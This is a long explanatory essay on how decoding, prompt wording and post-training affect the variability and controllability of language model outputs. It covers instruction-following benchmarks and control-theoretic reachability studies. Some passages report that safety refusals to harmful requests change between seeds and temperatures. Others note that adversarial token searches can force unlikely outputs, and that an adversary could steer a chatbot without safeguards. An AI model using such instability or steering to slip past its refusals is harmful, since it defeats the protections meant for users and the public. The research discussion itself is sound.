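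Greedy decoding always produces the same output for a given prompt, but there are still points where a different token could lead to a different answer. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes a small Llama model solving a problem about a birthday party. The model wrote "There are 4 friends", followed by a comma, and left the host out of its count. When the researchers weakened the model's preference for common tokens, it wrote "There are 4 friends invited" and reached the right answer. "Invited" had already been among the model's top three candidates before the change. This is one of three hand-picked examples, so it doesn't show how often such a change would help.

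### Whether a more detailed prompt narrows the replies

In *Understanding the Relationship between Prompts and Response Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024) prove that, under their assumptions, the more relevant information a prompt contains, the less uncertain the idea behind the reply becomes. In their theory, the model works out what the prompt is about, finds a matching idea for a reply, and puts the idea into words. They assume that a well-trained model has learned to do all three. With enough relevant information, the only uncertainty left comes from different ways of wording the same idea and from any flaws in how the model matches ideas to prompts.

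In Reynolds and McDonell's terms, detail reduces interpretational multiplicity but leaves some dynamic multiplicity. However, Zhang and colleagues' proof depends heavily on their definition of an informative prompt, which is roughly one that contains more information about the relevant concept. They also report that adding information about other concepts can make the replies more uncertain.

Even relevant information can increase uncertainty. Suppose a user mentions a cough, and a model assigns probability 0.95 to "cold" and 0.05 to "pneumonia". The entropy is 0.29 bits. If the user adds a symptom that makes the two equally likely, the entropy rises to 1 bit. Information theory guarantees only that extra information doesn't increase entropy on average.

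Yang and colleagues found that more context in the prompt sometimes raised the branching factor. They suggest this may be because instructions about what to avoid are hard to process. They also gave a model a task and part of a plan, then told it what had happened. The branching factor was higher when they said something had upset the plan than when they said everything had gone as expected. The model's greater uncertainty was arguably a good response to the setback.

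### How post-training narrows the replies

Post-training affected the branching factor more than the prompt's level of detail or the model's size or generation did. Yang and colleagues found that it typically reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold. At the start of a reply, the branching factor sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, a branching factor of 12 is equivalent to about 250,000 equally likely openings, and one of 1.2 to about two and a half.

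Post-trained models should depend less on the decoding settings because they have fewer likely tokens to choose from. Yang and colleagues compared a cautious setting (temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9) with unrestricted sampling at temperature 1 on science questions. With unrestricted sampling, the accuracy of Llama 3 70B fell from 78.0 to 63.5 percent without post-training, but only from 78.5 to 75.9 percent with it. They summarise the loss for post-trained models as less than 10 percent, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell by about 20 percent, from 63.0 to 50.5.

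In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the narrowing through the training of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after every stage. They generated 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks and used another model to measure how much the replies differed in meaning. The table shows the change in variety at each stage, as a percentage of the original model's variety.

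| Version | Learning from example answers | Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think's answers lost most of their variety when it was trained on examples that two other models had written. Instruct was built from that version of Think, but its training examples came from more sources. Its answers regained some of the lost variety, then lost it again in the next stage of training. This suggests that the choice of examples affects variety, although Think and Instruct also differed in other ways.

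The replies became more alike in meaning but not in wording. On a creative writing task, Think's score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for variety of vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A user might therefore get 16 replies that are worded differently but tell much the same story. An automatic judge still preferred Think's stories to the original model's more than 97 percent of the time.

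Some of the lost variety came from mistakes. On school maths problems, the original model was right 56 percent of the time and Think 93 percent, so Think had fewer wrong answers to add variety. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38 percent of the loss remained on a programming task. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83 percent remained, so the correct replies themselves had become much less varied.

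Post-training lowers H(Y|X), the uncertainty that remains about the output once we know the prompt, but this doesn't show that the prompt has more control. A model that answered "I can't help with that" to everything would leave no uncertainty, yet its prompts would have no influence. Post-training can also lower H(Y), the overall uncertainty about the output, by making the replies to different prompts more alike. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier research that found both reductions. To know whether the prompt has gained control, we would have to compare the two, which we can't do by measuring the variety of replies to one prompt at a time.

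### How much control makes someone an author

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) addresses whether someone who writes a prompt is the author of what a generative AI system produces. According to The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little*, the Office holds that prompts alone are not enough, because they don't give the user enough control over how the system carries them out. It compares prompting to a "throw of the dice". A work can still qualify for copyright if a person makes substantial creative additions, feeds in their own work, or creatively selects and arranges the material.

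The comparison with dice is too strong if taken literally, since a person who throws fair dice has no influence on the numbers, while a prompt can make the subject of a picture almost certain. The Office makes a better argument in its dispute with Jason Allen, who entered more than 600 prompts into the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won first place at the Colorado State Fair. Brooks (2026) explains in *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* that the Office regards prompts as ideas or instructions and says the AI system determines how the final work expresses them. On this argument, a prompt could fix the subject completely and still leave the system to determine the expression, which is the part that copyright protects.

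Allen replies that Midjourney is a tool like a camera, and that 600 prompts are easily enough to make the work original. How much control those prompts gave him depends on how he used them. If he had run one prompt 600 times and kept the best picture, his choice among 600 options would have provided at most about 9 bits of information. If he had instead chosen between two pictures in each of 600 rounds, with each round building on the last, his choices could have provided up to 600 bits, not counting the words he typed. The law doesn't measure authorship in bits, but the comparison shows why his authorship can't be judged from the number of prompts alone. The Office also says that time, effort and repeated attempts are no substitute for human creation.

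The Beijing Internet Court reached a different conclusion in Li v. Liu in November 2023. It granted copyright protection to a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, because the user's choice and adjustment of prompts and settings reflected their own intellectual effort. A court in Munich later denied protection to AI-generated images that it considered too generic, but left open the possibility of protecting images with substantial human input.

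In March 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Stephen Thaler, who wanted to register a picture with his AI system as its author. The decision left the lower courts' rulings against him in place but did not settle whether a person can be the author of a picture made with prompts. The Copyright Office has also refused Midjourney users who described AI as their tool, according to PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026). But in 2025, the maker of the image program Invoke obtained copyright for an AI-generated image on the grounds that it contained enough human authorship, according to PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted*. Allen's lawsuit could bring a court ruling on prompts. It was still pending in November 2026, when Myers's *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (2026) reported that both sides had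 asked for a decision without a trial.

All these disputes are about images. Many image generators start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, so measurements of how language models choose tokens don't directly apply to them. A user's control over the output can also vary more with text than with images. Someone who asks for "a poem about the sea" leaves nearly every word to the model, while someone who pastes in their own poem and asks for spelling corrections has already chosen almost all of the words.

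## Whether removing randomness makes a model follow instructions

Even if sampling sometimes leads a model to disobey, removing the randomness does not ensure that it follows instructions. Greedy decoding on batch-invariant software gives the same reply to the same prompt every time, whether that reply is right or wrong. People also rarely give an instruction twice in exactly the same words, and a reworded prompt may get a different reply.

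### Determinism and predictability

A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. It is predictable if its user can tell, at least roughly, what it will do. A system can have either property without the other.

| | The user can rely on the result | The user can't rely on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | A calculator | A cryptographic hash |
| Random | A thermostat with small errors | A slot machine |

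A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but adding one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows how to predict the string without running the function. A thermostat set to 20 degrees, by contrast, might keep a room between 19.8 and 20.2, so its owner can't predict the exact temperature but still gets a warm room.

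Greedy decoding can make a language model's output deterministic, but that doesn't establish whether the model follows instructions.

Suppose two models each follow an instruction 90 percent of the time, averaged across different wordings. Model A is deterministic and always follows nine wordings in ten and never the tenth. Model B is random and follows every wording with probability 0.9. If a company picks one wording and uses it 1,000 times, it will get either no failures or 1,000 failures from model A, and about 100 from model B. The company can find out which result it will get from A with one test run, but one successful run of B is little help in predicting the next.

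This advantage depends on never changing the prompt. If 1,000 customers each phrase the instruction in their own way, both models will fail about 100 of them. Even a company with a fixed instruction usually adds each customer's message to it, so the model receives a different prompt every time.

### What greedy decoding fixes

When a choice between two tokens settles whether a model follows an instruction, greedy decoding makes the model do every time what it would do most often under sampling. Suppose the model is told to reply in French, and the first word, either a French one or an English one, settles the language of the reply. Under greedy decoding, the model always follows the instruction if the French word has probability 0.9, but never follows it if that probability is 0.4.

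Whether greedy decoding raises the average success rate depends on the prompts. If a model follows instructions with probability 0.9 on one prompt and 0.6 on another, and the two are equally common, greedy decoding raises the success rate from 75 to 100 percent. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, it lowers the rate from 65 to 50 percent. Greedy decoding therefore helps most when the model usually follows the instruction but sampling occasionally produces a response that doesn't.

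Repeatable output also makes debugging and auditing easier. For example, a developer who edits one line of a prompt can attribute any change in the reply to that edit. Thinking Machines Lab treats varying output as a bug, both for reasons like these and because it can destabilise training.

### The case against determinism as the default

Joshi and colleagues disagree, writing that language models "are not compilers" and claiming in their paper's subtitle that deterministic inference "kills". They argue that a language model implements a distribution over replies, and that one greedy reply hides nearly all of it, including both good answers and failures.

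Their position is milder than the subtitle suggests. They accept determinism for debugging, for reinforcement learning that needs exact repetition, and for regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't broken anything. They oppose making it the default for evaluating models and for running them in products. There they care more about distributional reproducibility and semantic stability than about bitwise determinism, because they want any variation to reflect the model's uncertainty instead of rounding errors.

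Neither distributional reproducibility nor semantic stability guarantees that a model will follow instructions. A model that consistently fails to follow an instruction in 30 percent of runs is still distributionally reproducible, and one that fails however the instruction is worded is still semantically stable. Both properties make a model's behaviour easier to measure, but someone still has to check that the model does what they want.

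### What the experiments compared

Joshi and colleagues tested 17 models on four tasks from GLUE, an older benchmark of short language problems. One task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. They reworded the problems in three ways that kept the correct answer: as paraphrases, with small changes such as synonyms, and with wording meant to confuse. Each model answered each problem once with greedy decoding and ten times at temperature 0.7, where the most common of the ten answers counted.

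They then divided the accuracy on the rewritten problems by the accuracy on the originals, so a score of 1 means the rewriting did not reduce accuracy. Depending on the task, GPT-4o scored 0.75 to 0.84 with greedy decoding and 0.87 to 0.93 with voting. Claude scored 0.79 to 0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85 to 0.91 with voting. Voting scored higher in most cases, though Vicuna-7B, a small open model, did slightly better with greedy decoding when judging whether a sentence was positive or negative.

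This compares one answer with a vote among ten, and voting reduces the effect of randomness. The result supports asking ten times, and an engineer could do that and still get a repeatable answer by fixing the ten seeds and the numerical environment.

Voting can beat greedy decoding when the right answer's probability is split among several phrasings. Suppose the right answer has three phrasings with probability 0.2 each, and the wrong answer has one with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks the wrong answer, although 60 percent of samples are right. A vote among nine samples is right 73 percent of the time. Joshi and colleagues give the same figure for a similar example.

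When the whole answer is a single letter, the most common letter over many samples is the one greedy decoding picks, so voting can't improve on greedy decoding. The GLUE prompts restricted the answer to options such as A, B or C. Large gains from voting therefore need an explanation, such as models writing something else before the letter.

A second experiment tested instructions closer to everyday ones. It used InstruSum, a set of news articles with requirements for their summaries, such as length, focus and format. A summary succeeded only if it scored well enough on content, length, required keywords, forbidden phrases and style. The table gives the percentage of summaries that succeeded for five of the eight models or model families.

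| Model | One greedy summary | Best of eight samples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 30 | 35 |
| LLaMA-2 | 34 | 40 |
| Gemma-2 | 45 | 58 |
| LLaMA-3 | 48 | 64 |
| Mixtral-8×22B | 49 | 68 |

Most of the improvement came from length and style. For LLaMA-3, the average style score rose from 0.58 to 0.69, while the content score rose only from 0.82 to 0.84.

However, the software picked the best of the eight sampled summaries using the same scores that decided whether a summary succeeded, while greedy decoding had only one attempt. To find out whether randomness itself helps, we would need to compare greedy decoding with a single random sample per article. The study's design included that sample, but the table of results has no row for it.

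The missing figure could be low. If each sample succeeded with probability 0.12 and the software always recognised a success, the chance of at least one success in eight would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.12)^8 \approx 0.64$$

This matches LLaMA-3's result, even though a single sample would be far worse than the greedy summary. The true rate for one sample was probably above 12 percent, because some articles are harder than others, but nothing in the table shows that it was above 48 percent.

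The paper's exact numbers may also be unreliable. Its text gives a gain of 10 to 13 points from eight samples for LLaMA-3, Gemma-2 and Mixtral-8×22B, but the table implies gains of 16, 13 and 19 points, respectively. The caption of another figure, a plot of accuracy against the number of samples, includes the word "Placeholder".

In a third experiment, Joshi and colleagues examined reasoning problems that greedy decoding got wrong. If at least one of several samples was right, they called the problem a "collapsed failure", meaning that the model could solve it even though greedy decoding did not. One of their three test sets consists of yes-or-no questions. Guessing the answer to such a question with eight coin flips would produce at least one right answer more than 99 percent of the time, so a single correct sample there is hardly evidence of ability.

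Joshi and colleagues also claim that greedy testing underestimates safety risks, because rare harmful replies appear only over many samples and rewordings. The statistics support part of this. If a harmful reply appears in 1 percent of runs, a single run has a 99 percent chance of missing it, and testers need about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. But testers should use the same decoding method as the product. If the product uses greedy decoding on repeatable software, one run shows what everyone who enters that exact prompt will get, and the remaining risk comes from other prompts.

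The experiments therefore show that a single run is poor evidence of what a model can do, but not that repeatable output makes a model worse at following instructions.

### The same order in other words

Even with greedy decoding, a prompt's wording still affects whether a model follows its instructions. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a short program can check. One prompt asks for a blog post about sleep with at least 400 words.

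The researchers used a language model to help write nine variants of each prompt. Three reworded it, three added a requirement that didn't conflict with the first, and three slightly changed the requirement or the task, for example by asking for around 450 words. A model passed only if it followed the instructions in the original prompt and all nine variants. The researchers tested 46 models, using greedy decoding by default.

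GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, followed 95.9 percent of the original prompts but followed all ten versions of a prompt in only 78.4 percent of cases. For Qwen3-0.6B, the weakest model, the figures were 58.0 and 22.2 percent.

Any model scores lower when it has to follow all ten versions of a prompt than when it has to follow one. If GPT-5 had followed each version with an independent probability of 0.959, it would have passed all ten 66 percent of the time. It passed more often than that, so its failures were probably concentrated in certain groups of prompts. Concentrated failures are better than evenly spread ones for a user who can find out which groups are affected.

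Controlling a model by adjusting its prompt may be difficult, because a small change in the prompt can cause a large change in the output. In a preliminary test, researchers changed only the requested number of words, from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make Qwen3-8B fail many prompts that it had passed.

To compare the effects of wording and sampling, Dong and colleagues also ran each original prompt ten times at temperature 1 on four open models. The table gives the percentage of cases in which every reply followed the instructions.

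| Model | Original prompt once | Original prompt ten times | Ten versions of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |

Repeated sampling lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by 6.5 points, and varying the prompt lowered it by 21.1. Greedy decoding would prevent most of the first loss but none of the second, which occurred even with greedy decoding.

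Only part of the second loss comes from rewording the same instruction. When the researchers counted just the original prompt and its three rewordings, GPT-5 passed all four versions in 90.4 percent of cases. The figure was 86.5 percent for variants with an extra requirement and 88.7 percent for those with a changed requirement or task. GPT-5 handled rewording best, but a company that tests one prompt and then lets customers add their own requests will face all three kinds of change. IFEval checks only requirements such as length and format, so these scores don't measure the quality of the content.

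*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit that uses five versions of each prompt, defines those versions loosely. For multiple-choice reasoning questions, one version adds three worked examples, another tells the model to think step by step, and a third gives no explicit instruction. A difference in results between these versions could reflect the extra help as well as the wording.

There may also be no best wording to recommend. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (2025) compared six wordings of an instruction on 36 models. Adding "in the specified order" generally helped the models keep to the order, but each wording's results varied so much between models that the researchers couldn't identify one that worked for all of them.

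Dong and colleagues tried to predict, before a model replied, which prompts it would follow. They scored each method by how often it ranked a prompt the model followed above one it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Asking the model how confident it was scored 0.55 for Qwen3-8B and 0.52 for Qwen2.5-7B. A simple classifier that used the model's internal numbers scored 0.76 for both. The internal numbers therefore give some warning of failure, but a user who sees only text has almost no access to it.

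The most effective remedy they tried was to generate several replies at temperature 1 and use a program to pick one that followed the instructions. This needed randomness, because repeating a greedy run would have produced the same reply each time. With three samples per prompt, Qwen3 4B scored higher on the ten-version test than Llama 3.3 70B did with greedy decoding, and the benefit levelled off at about twelve samples. The result supports Joshi and colleagues' view that variation can be useful, at least for instructions that a program can check.

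### Refusals that change between runs

Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but whether a model refuses can also depend on chance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

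The table gives the percentage of requests for which the five seeds did not all produce the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

Greedy decoding reduced the average from 19.4 percent at temperature 1 to 7.8 percent. Greedy decoding also made a single test more informative. In a separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B with a different judge, one greedy run agreed with the majority of five runs for 98.7 percent of requests, compared with 90.3 percent at temperature 1.

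Seeds do not affect greedy decoding, so the remaining changes must have come from elsewhere. Larsen used ordinary software without settings for determinism, and Qwen 2.5 7B's five greedy replies matched exactly for only 17.6 percent of requests. The judge also gave different labels to identical replies for nine of the 154 requests where all five of Qwen 2.5's replies matched. Repeatable software and a consistent judge would eliminate both sources of variation.

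Over all temperatures and seeds, the label changed for an average of 24.9 percent of requests. That figure fell to 11.4 percent when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, so more than half of these requests varied only between refusal and partial answer.

A model that rarely changes its decision can still refuse less often than other models. Across all 20 settings, Gemma 3 12B changed its decision on the fewest requests, 18.4 percent, but it also refused least often, in 78.5 percent of replies. Qwen 3 8B changed its decision on 27.7 percent of requests and refused in 92.5 percent of replies. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent of replies, so removing randomness did not reduce it. Larsen warns that this may be because replies at high temperatures are less coherent, and that larger models may behave differently.

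The least stable decisions were about copyright. For 89 percent of the 112 requests that Larsen's keyword search put in this category, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was this unstable. Larsen suggests that safety training gives models clear guidance about self-harm but less clear guidance about whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. If so, clearer training would address the cause of the instability. Greedy decoding would only make the model give the same answer each time it received a particular borderline request, and that answer might be wrong.

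## Whether a wanted output can be reached from any starting point

An instruction may fail because the user worded it badly, or because no wording would have worked. Advice on writing prompts usually assumes the wording was bad. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with regulating machines such as heaters and aircraft, offers a way to test whether any wording could have worked.

### How control theory states the question

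Suppose someone warms a room with a small heater. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, such as the current temperature and the weather. The control input is the dial setting, and the readout is the thermometer reading. The reachable set contains every reading that some dial setting can produce from the present state. It might run from 10 to 24 degrees on a mild day and from 2 to 16 on a freezing one.

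The room is controllable over a range of temperatures if the heater can reach all of them from every starting state. With only these two kinds of day, that range is 10 to 16 degrees, where the two reachable sets overlap. It doesn't include 20 degrees, because the heater can't reach that on a freezing day however the owner turns the dial.

| Term | Heater | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| State | Temperature and weather | The conversation so far |
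| Control input | Setting of the dial | The user's next message |
| Readout | Thermometer reading | A measurement of the reply, such as its length |
| Reachable set | Readings the dial can bring about today | Values that some message can bring about in this conversation |
| Controllability | Every wanted temperature is reachable on every day | Every wanted value is reachable from every conversation |

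Reachability only means that a suitable input exists. Finding it is a separate problem, which engineers call designing a controller.

A chatbot's reachable set depends heavily on which inputs we allow. Most chatbots will repeat a short sentence when asked, so almost any short sentence is reachable if the user already knows it. This doesn't help a user who wants the chatbot to write a letter for them. Researchers therefore have to limit the inputs, for example by their length or by what they may mention.

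Researchers also differ on how reliably an input must produce an output before that output counts as reachable. In their survey *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) say the field is fragmented and has no unified framework.

### Reaching a meaning almost every time

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt leads to it with probability close to one within a limited number of steps. A sentence is meaningful if someone could put it together from pieces of text on the internet, which excludes strings of random tokens. The output's wording may vary, because they define a meaning as a class of sentences that a classifier treats as equivalent.

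They contrast this with the much weaker condition that the model produces the sentence with a probability above zero. A sampler that draws from the full vocabulary meets the weaker condition for nearly any text, since softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. But most of those texts are so improbable that the sampler would produce them less than once in the lifetime of the universe.

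Soatto and colleagues treat a conversation as a system in which the user is the controller and adds a message at every other turn. They conclude that the user can steer a chatbot to any meaning. This would help users but create a problem for the companies that run chatbots, because an adversary could do the same unless the designer adds safeguards.

However, the conclusion depends on Soatto and colleagues' postulate that a well-trained model matches the meanings of inputs one to one with the meanings of outputs, which would let a user work back from a wanted meaning to a prompt that produces it. This postulate is very close to what they set out to show. If post-training made a model refuse a certain request however the user phrased it, no prompt would produce the requested meaning, and the postulate would be false for that model. Their proofs show what follows from the postulate, but experiments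 are needed to test whether models satisfy it.

### Steering a single token

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, ran an early experiment of this kind on three models that are now old, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles. For each passage, a search program looked for a string of at most 10 tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the model produce the article's next token under greedy decoding. The search succeeded more than 97 percent of the time.

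They then tried less likely targets.

| Target token | Share of targets reached |
|---|---|
| The token that came next in the article | Over 97% for all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens that the model ranked highest | At least 85% for all three models |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46% for Falcon-7b |

Some of the tokens that a model had ranked lowest became its first choice after the program added four tokens or fewer. The number of tokens added had little to do with how unlikely the target had been. So a token that is unlikely under one prompt can still be reached under another.

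The percentages are lower bounds, because the search may have missed strings that would have worked. Bhargava and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much a string can change the output of a single attention layer. If the passage moves the layer's output too far from the target, no string of k tokens can bring it back, and the largest distance a string can correct grows in proportion to k. The theorem does not cover a whole model.

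These results support only part of Soatto and colleagues' account. One of their theorems guarantees control if, roughly, the user can get every possible next token by changing a single input token. On Falcon-7b, the search could choose ten tokens freely and still reached only 46 percent of the wanted tokens, which gives little reason to think that real models meet this condition. However, many of the tokens it failed to reach would have made nonsense, which Soatto and colleagues exclude.

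Steering one token is also very different from getting a model to do a task. The search program was given the exact target token and, for all but the shortest strings, used the model's internal calculations to search for a string that would produce it. A person who asks for a summary has neither advantage. A useful instruction also has to work for many passages, while each string had to work for only one. And a real reply has hundreds of tokens, so getting the first one right does not ensure that the rest will be right.

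The model may not reliably produce even the one token. The most probable token may have a probability of only 0.2, so a sampler would pick it in one run out of five, whereas Soatto and colleagues require near certainty.

### Treating a conversation as a control process

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, most of them researchers at Apple, extended the question to whole replies and to conversations of several turns. They define a dialogue process by two equations:

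$$x_t = \phi(x_0,\dots,x_{t-1};\, u_0,\dots,u_{t-1})$$

$$y_t = h(x_t)$$

Here x₀ is everything in the conversation before the user's request. The user's messages, starting with that request, are u₀, u₁ and so on, and x_t is the model's reply at turn t. The function φ is the model with its decoding settings, and the readout h turns a reply into a measurement y. For example, if the user cares about length, h counts the characters. The reachable set from x₀ after t turns contains every measurement that some sequence of messages can produce.

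Nobody can calculate this set for a real model, so Cheng and colleagues estimate it by running many conversations. In each one, they pick a request at random from a fixed range, such as "Write a string of N characters" where N is any number from 1 to 10, and record the output.

Two approximations make the problem manageable. The first is a tolerance for measurements on a continuous scale. A program that scores formality can return any value between 0 and 1, but a model writes in discrete tokens, so its outputs can't hit every value exactly. With a tolerance of 0.1, the scale becomes ten classes, each 0.1 wide. The second is a threshold, p, for rare outputs. With p at 0.05, the method's guarantee covers only classes that make up at least one run in twenty. That probability reflects both the random choice of request and any randomness in the model.

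### How many runs the estimate needs

The first of their two theorems gives the number of runs for one starting state. If a class has a probability of at least p, the chance that m independent runs all miss it is at most (1 − p)^m. With N classes, the chance of missing one or more is at most N(1 − p)^m. To keep this below an error δ, we need

$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

(They also require m to be at least N, since ten classes can't all turn up in nine runs.) For ten classes, a threshold of 0.05 and an error of 0.05, this gives

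$$\frac{\log 0.005}{\log 0.95} \approx 103.3$$

so 104 runs are enough. The calculation uses no information about the model and would work equally well for a heater. Cheng and colleagues checked it on Gemma3-4B, a small model from Google, using 10,000 scored replies as a stand-in for the truth. About 40 runs were already enough in that case.

The theorem guarantees that the method won't miss common outputs, but it can also count rare ones as reached. A class with a probability of 0.01 falls below the threshold, yet it has a 65 percent chance of appearing at least once in 104 runs, which is enough for the method to count it.

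To look for rare outputs, testers would have to lower the threshold. One of the paper's examples is about toxic replies, with eight classes and a threshold of 0.001. It gives a sample size of 2,204, but the theorem requires 5,073. The smaller figure seems to come from mixing base-10 and natural logarithms.

### How many starting points the estimate needs

Controllability concerns every starting state, so the second theorem addresses how many to test. Cheng and colleagues allow some exceptions by including an output in the controllable set if at least a fraction 1 − α of starting states can reach it, with α set to 0.1 in their experiments. They sample k starting states, estimate the reachable set of each, and keep only the outputs that appear in every set.

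An output that fewer than 90 percent of starting states can reach should not be in the set. The chance that it nevertheless survives k checks is below 0.9^k. If ε is the amount of wrongly included output that we tolerate and δ_C is the chance of exceeding it, a standard result called Markov's inequality leads to

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\varepsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

With both error terms at 0.05, this is log 0.0025 / log 0.9, or about 56.9, so the test needs 57 starting states.

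It would be natural to combine the two results and run 104 conversations from each of 57 starting states, 5,928 in all. But the second theorem assumes that all 57 reachable sets are right. If each one separately has a 5 percent chance of error, the overall confidence that the theorem guarantees is only

$$0.95 \times 0.95^{57} \approx 0.05$$

For the overall result to be 95 percent reliable, each reachable set has to be far more reliable than that. One combination that works is 64 starting states with 198 runs each, or about 12,700 conversations. Cheng and colleagues' software automatically looks for the combination that needs the fewest conversations.

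Keeping only the outputs that all sampled states reach is also stricter than the definition. In one of the paper's examples, a conversation has four possible openings, and each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 can be reached from three of them. With α at 0.25, all four lengths are controllable by definition, but a test that included all four openings would reject every length. With α at 0.1, an output that 95 percent of starting states can reach should also count as controllable, but if the remaining states never produce it, it would pass 57 checks only about 5 percent of the time.

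Cheng and colleagues state that their estimate has no false negatives, but this is true only for outputs that every starting state can reach. A finding that a model is controllable is therefore stronger than a finding that it isn't, because a single awkward starting state can be enough to make the model fail.

### Asking for a given level of formality

In the main experiment, three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, had to write a story with a requested degree of formality, such as 25 percent. Another language model wrote the openings used as starting states, and a scoring program rated each story's formality from 0 to 1. If a story missed the requested value, the model received an automatic message with the requested and measured values and an instruction to try again. Each conversation lasted up to five turns. All three models used greedy decoding.

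Without examples in the prompt, none of the models was fully controllable after five turns, and all three leaned towards formal text. The researchers then put five examples in the first message, from "hey man how's it goin" for 0 percent formal to "Kind sir, please make your way to the terrace" for 100 percent. With these, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the whole range of formality by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not.

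The examples may have helped by explaining the scale. "25 percent formal" has no agreed meaning, and a prompt without examples doesn't show how the scoring program rates sentences. Some of the failures without examples may therefore have occurred because the model and the program used different scales. In three conversations that the researchers examined, Qwen3-4B usually started from the example closest to the requested value and changed a word or two, which fits this explanation.

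In tests without examples on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the share of the range that a model could reach kept growing with size, up to the largest model. But the 14-billion model still missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average. (The paper's text gives five turns for this test, while a caption gives one.) Two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so 0.25 is only slightly better than chance. A model that always wrote stories with a formality of 0.5 would also miss by 0.25 on average.

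### Results on other tasks

The same three models also had to write strings of 1 to 10 characters, sentences with a given average word length, and even or odd numbers. The table shows how much of each range they could reach with five examples and greedy decoding.

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Part | All | All |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
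| String of 1 to 10 characters | Under 80% | Under 80% | 80% |
| Even or odd number | Part | All | Part |

No model was best at every task, and success on one task did not predict success on another. Gemma3-4B reached the whole range of formality but could not reliably produce both even and odd numbers. Qwen3-4B produced even and odd numbers perfectly but reached only 7 percent of the average word lengths, often writing stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat".

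The word-length task was harder than it needed to be. One of its five examples gave the average word length of "Stop redistribution!" as 10, but the words have 4 and 14 letters, so the average is 9. This was the only example with long words, and the models mostly failed on long words.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiments with sampling at temperature 0.7. The broad pattern was the same, but the outputs varied more and followed the requests less closely. Removing the randomness therefore improved control somewhat, but it did not make an uncontrollable model controllable.

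### Reaching a value and commanding it

By the method's definition, a model is fully controllable if each output appears in at least one run, whether or not it was the output requested in that run. A model can therefore be fully controllable without doing what it is told.

Suppose users ask each of three imaginary models for one of ten levels of formality, and they request each level equally often. The first model always gives the requested level. The second always gives the opposite level, so a request for level 1 produces level 10. The third ignores the request and picks a level at random.

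| Model | Levels that count as reachable | Requests that produce the requested level |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the requested level | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Gives the opposite level | 10 of 10 | 0% |
| Picks a level at random | 10 of 10 | 10% |

Each level makes up a tenth of each model's runs, twice the threshold of one in twenty, so all three models are fully controllable over the ten levels. But only the first produces the level its users ask for. Users of the second could get the level they want by asking for the opposite, once they had noticed the pattern, while users of the third have no influence over the level.

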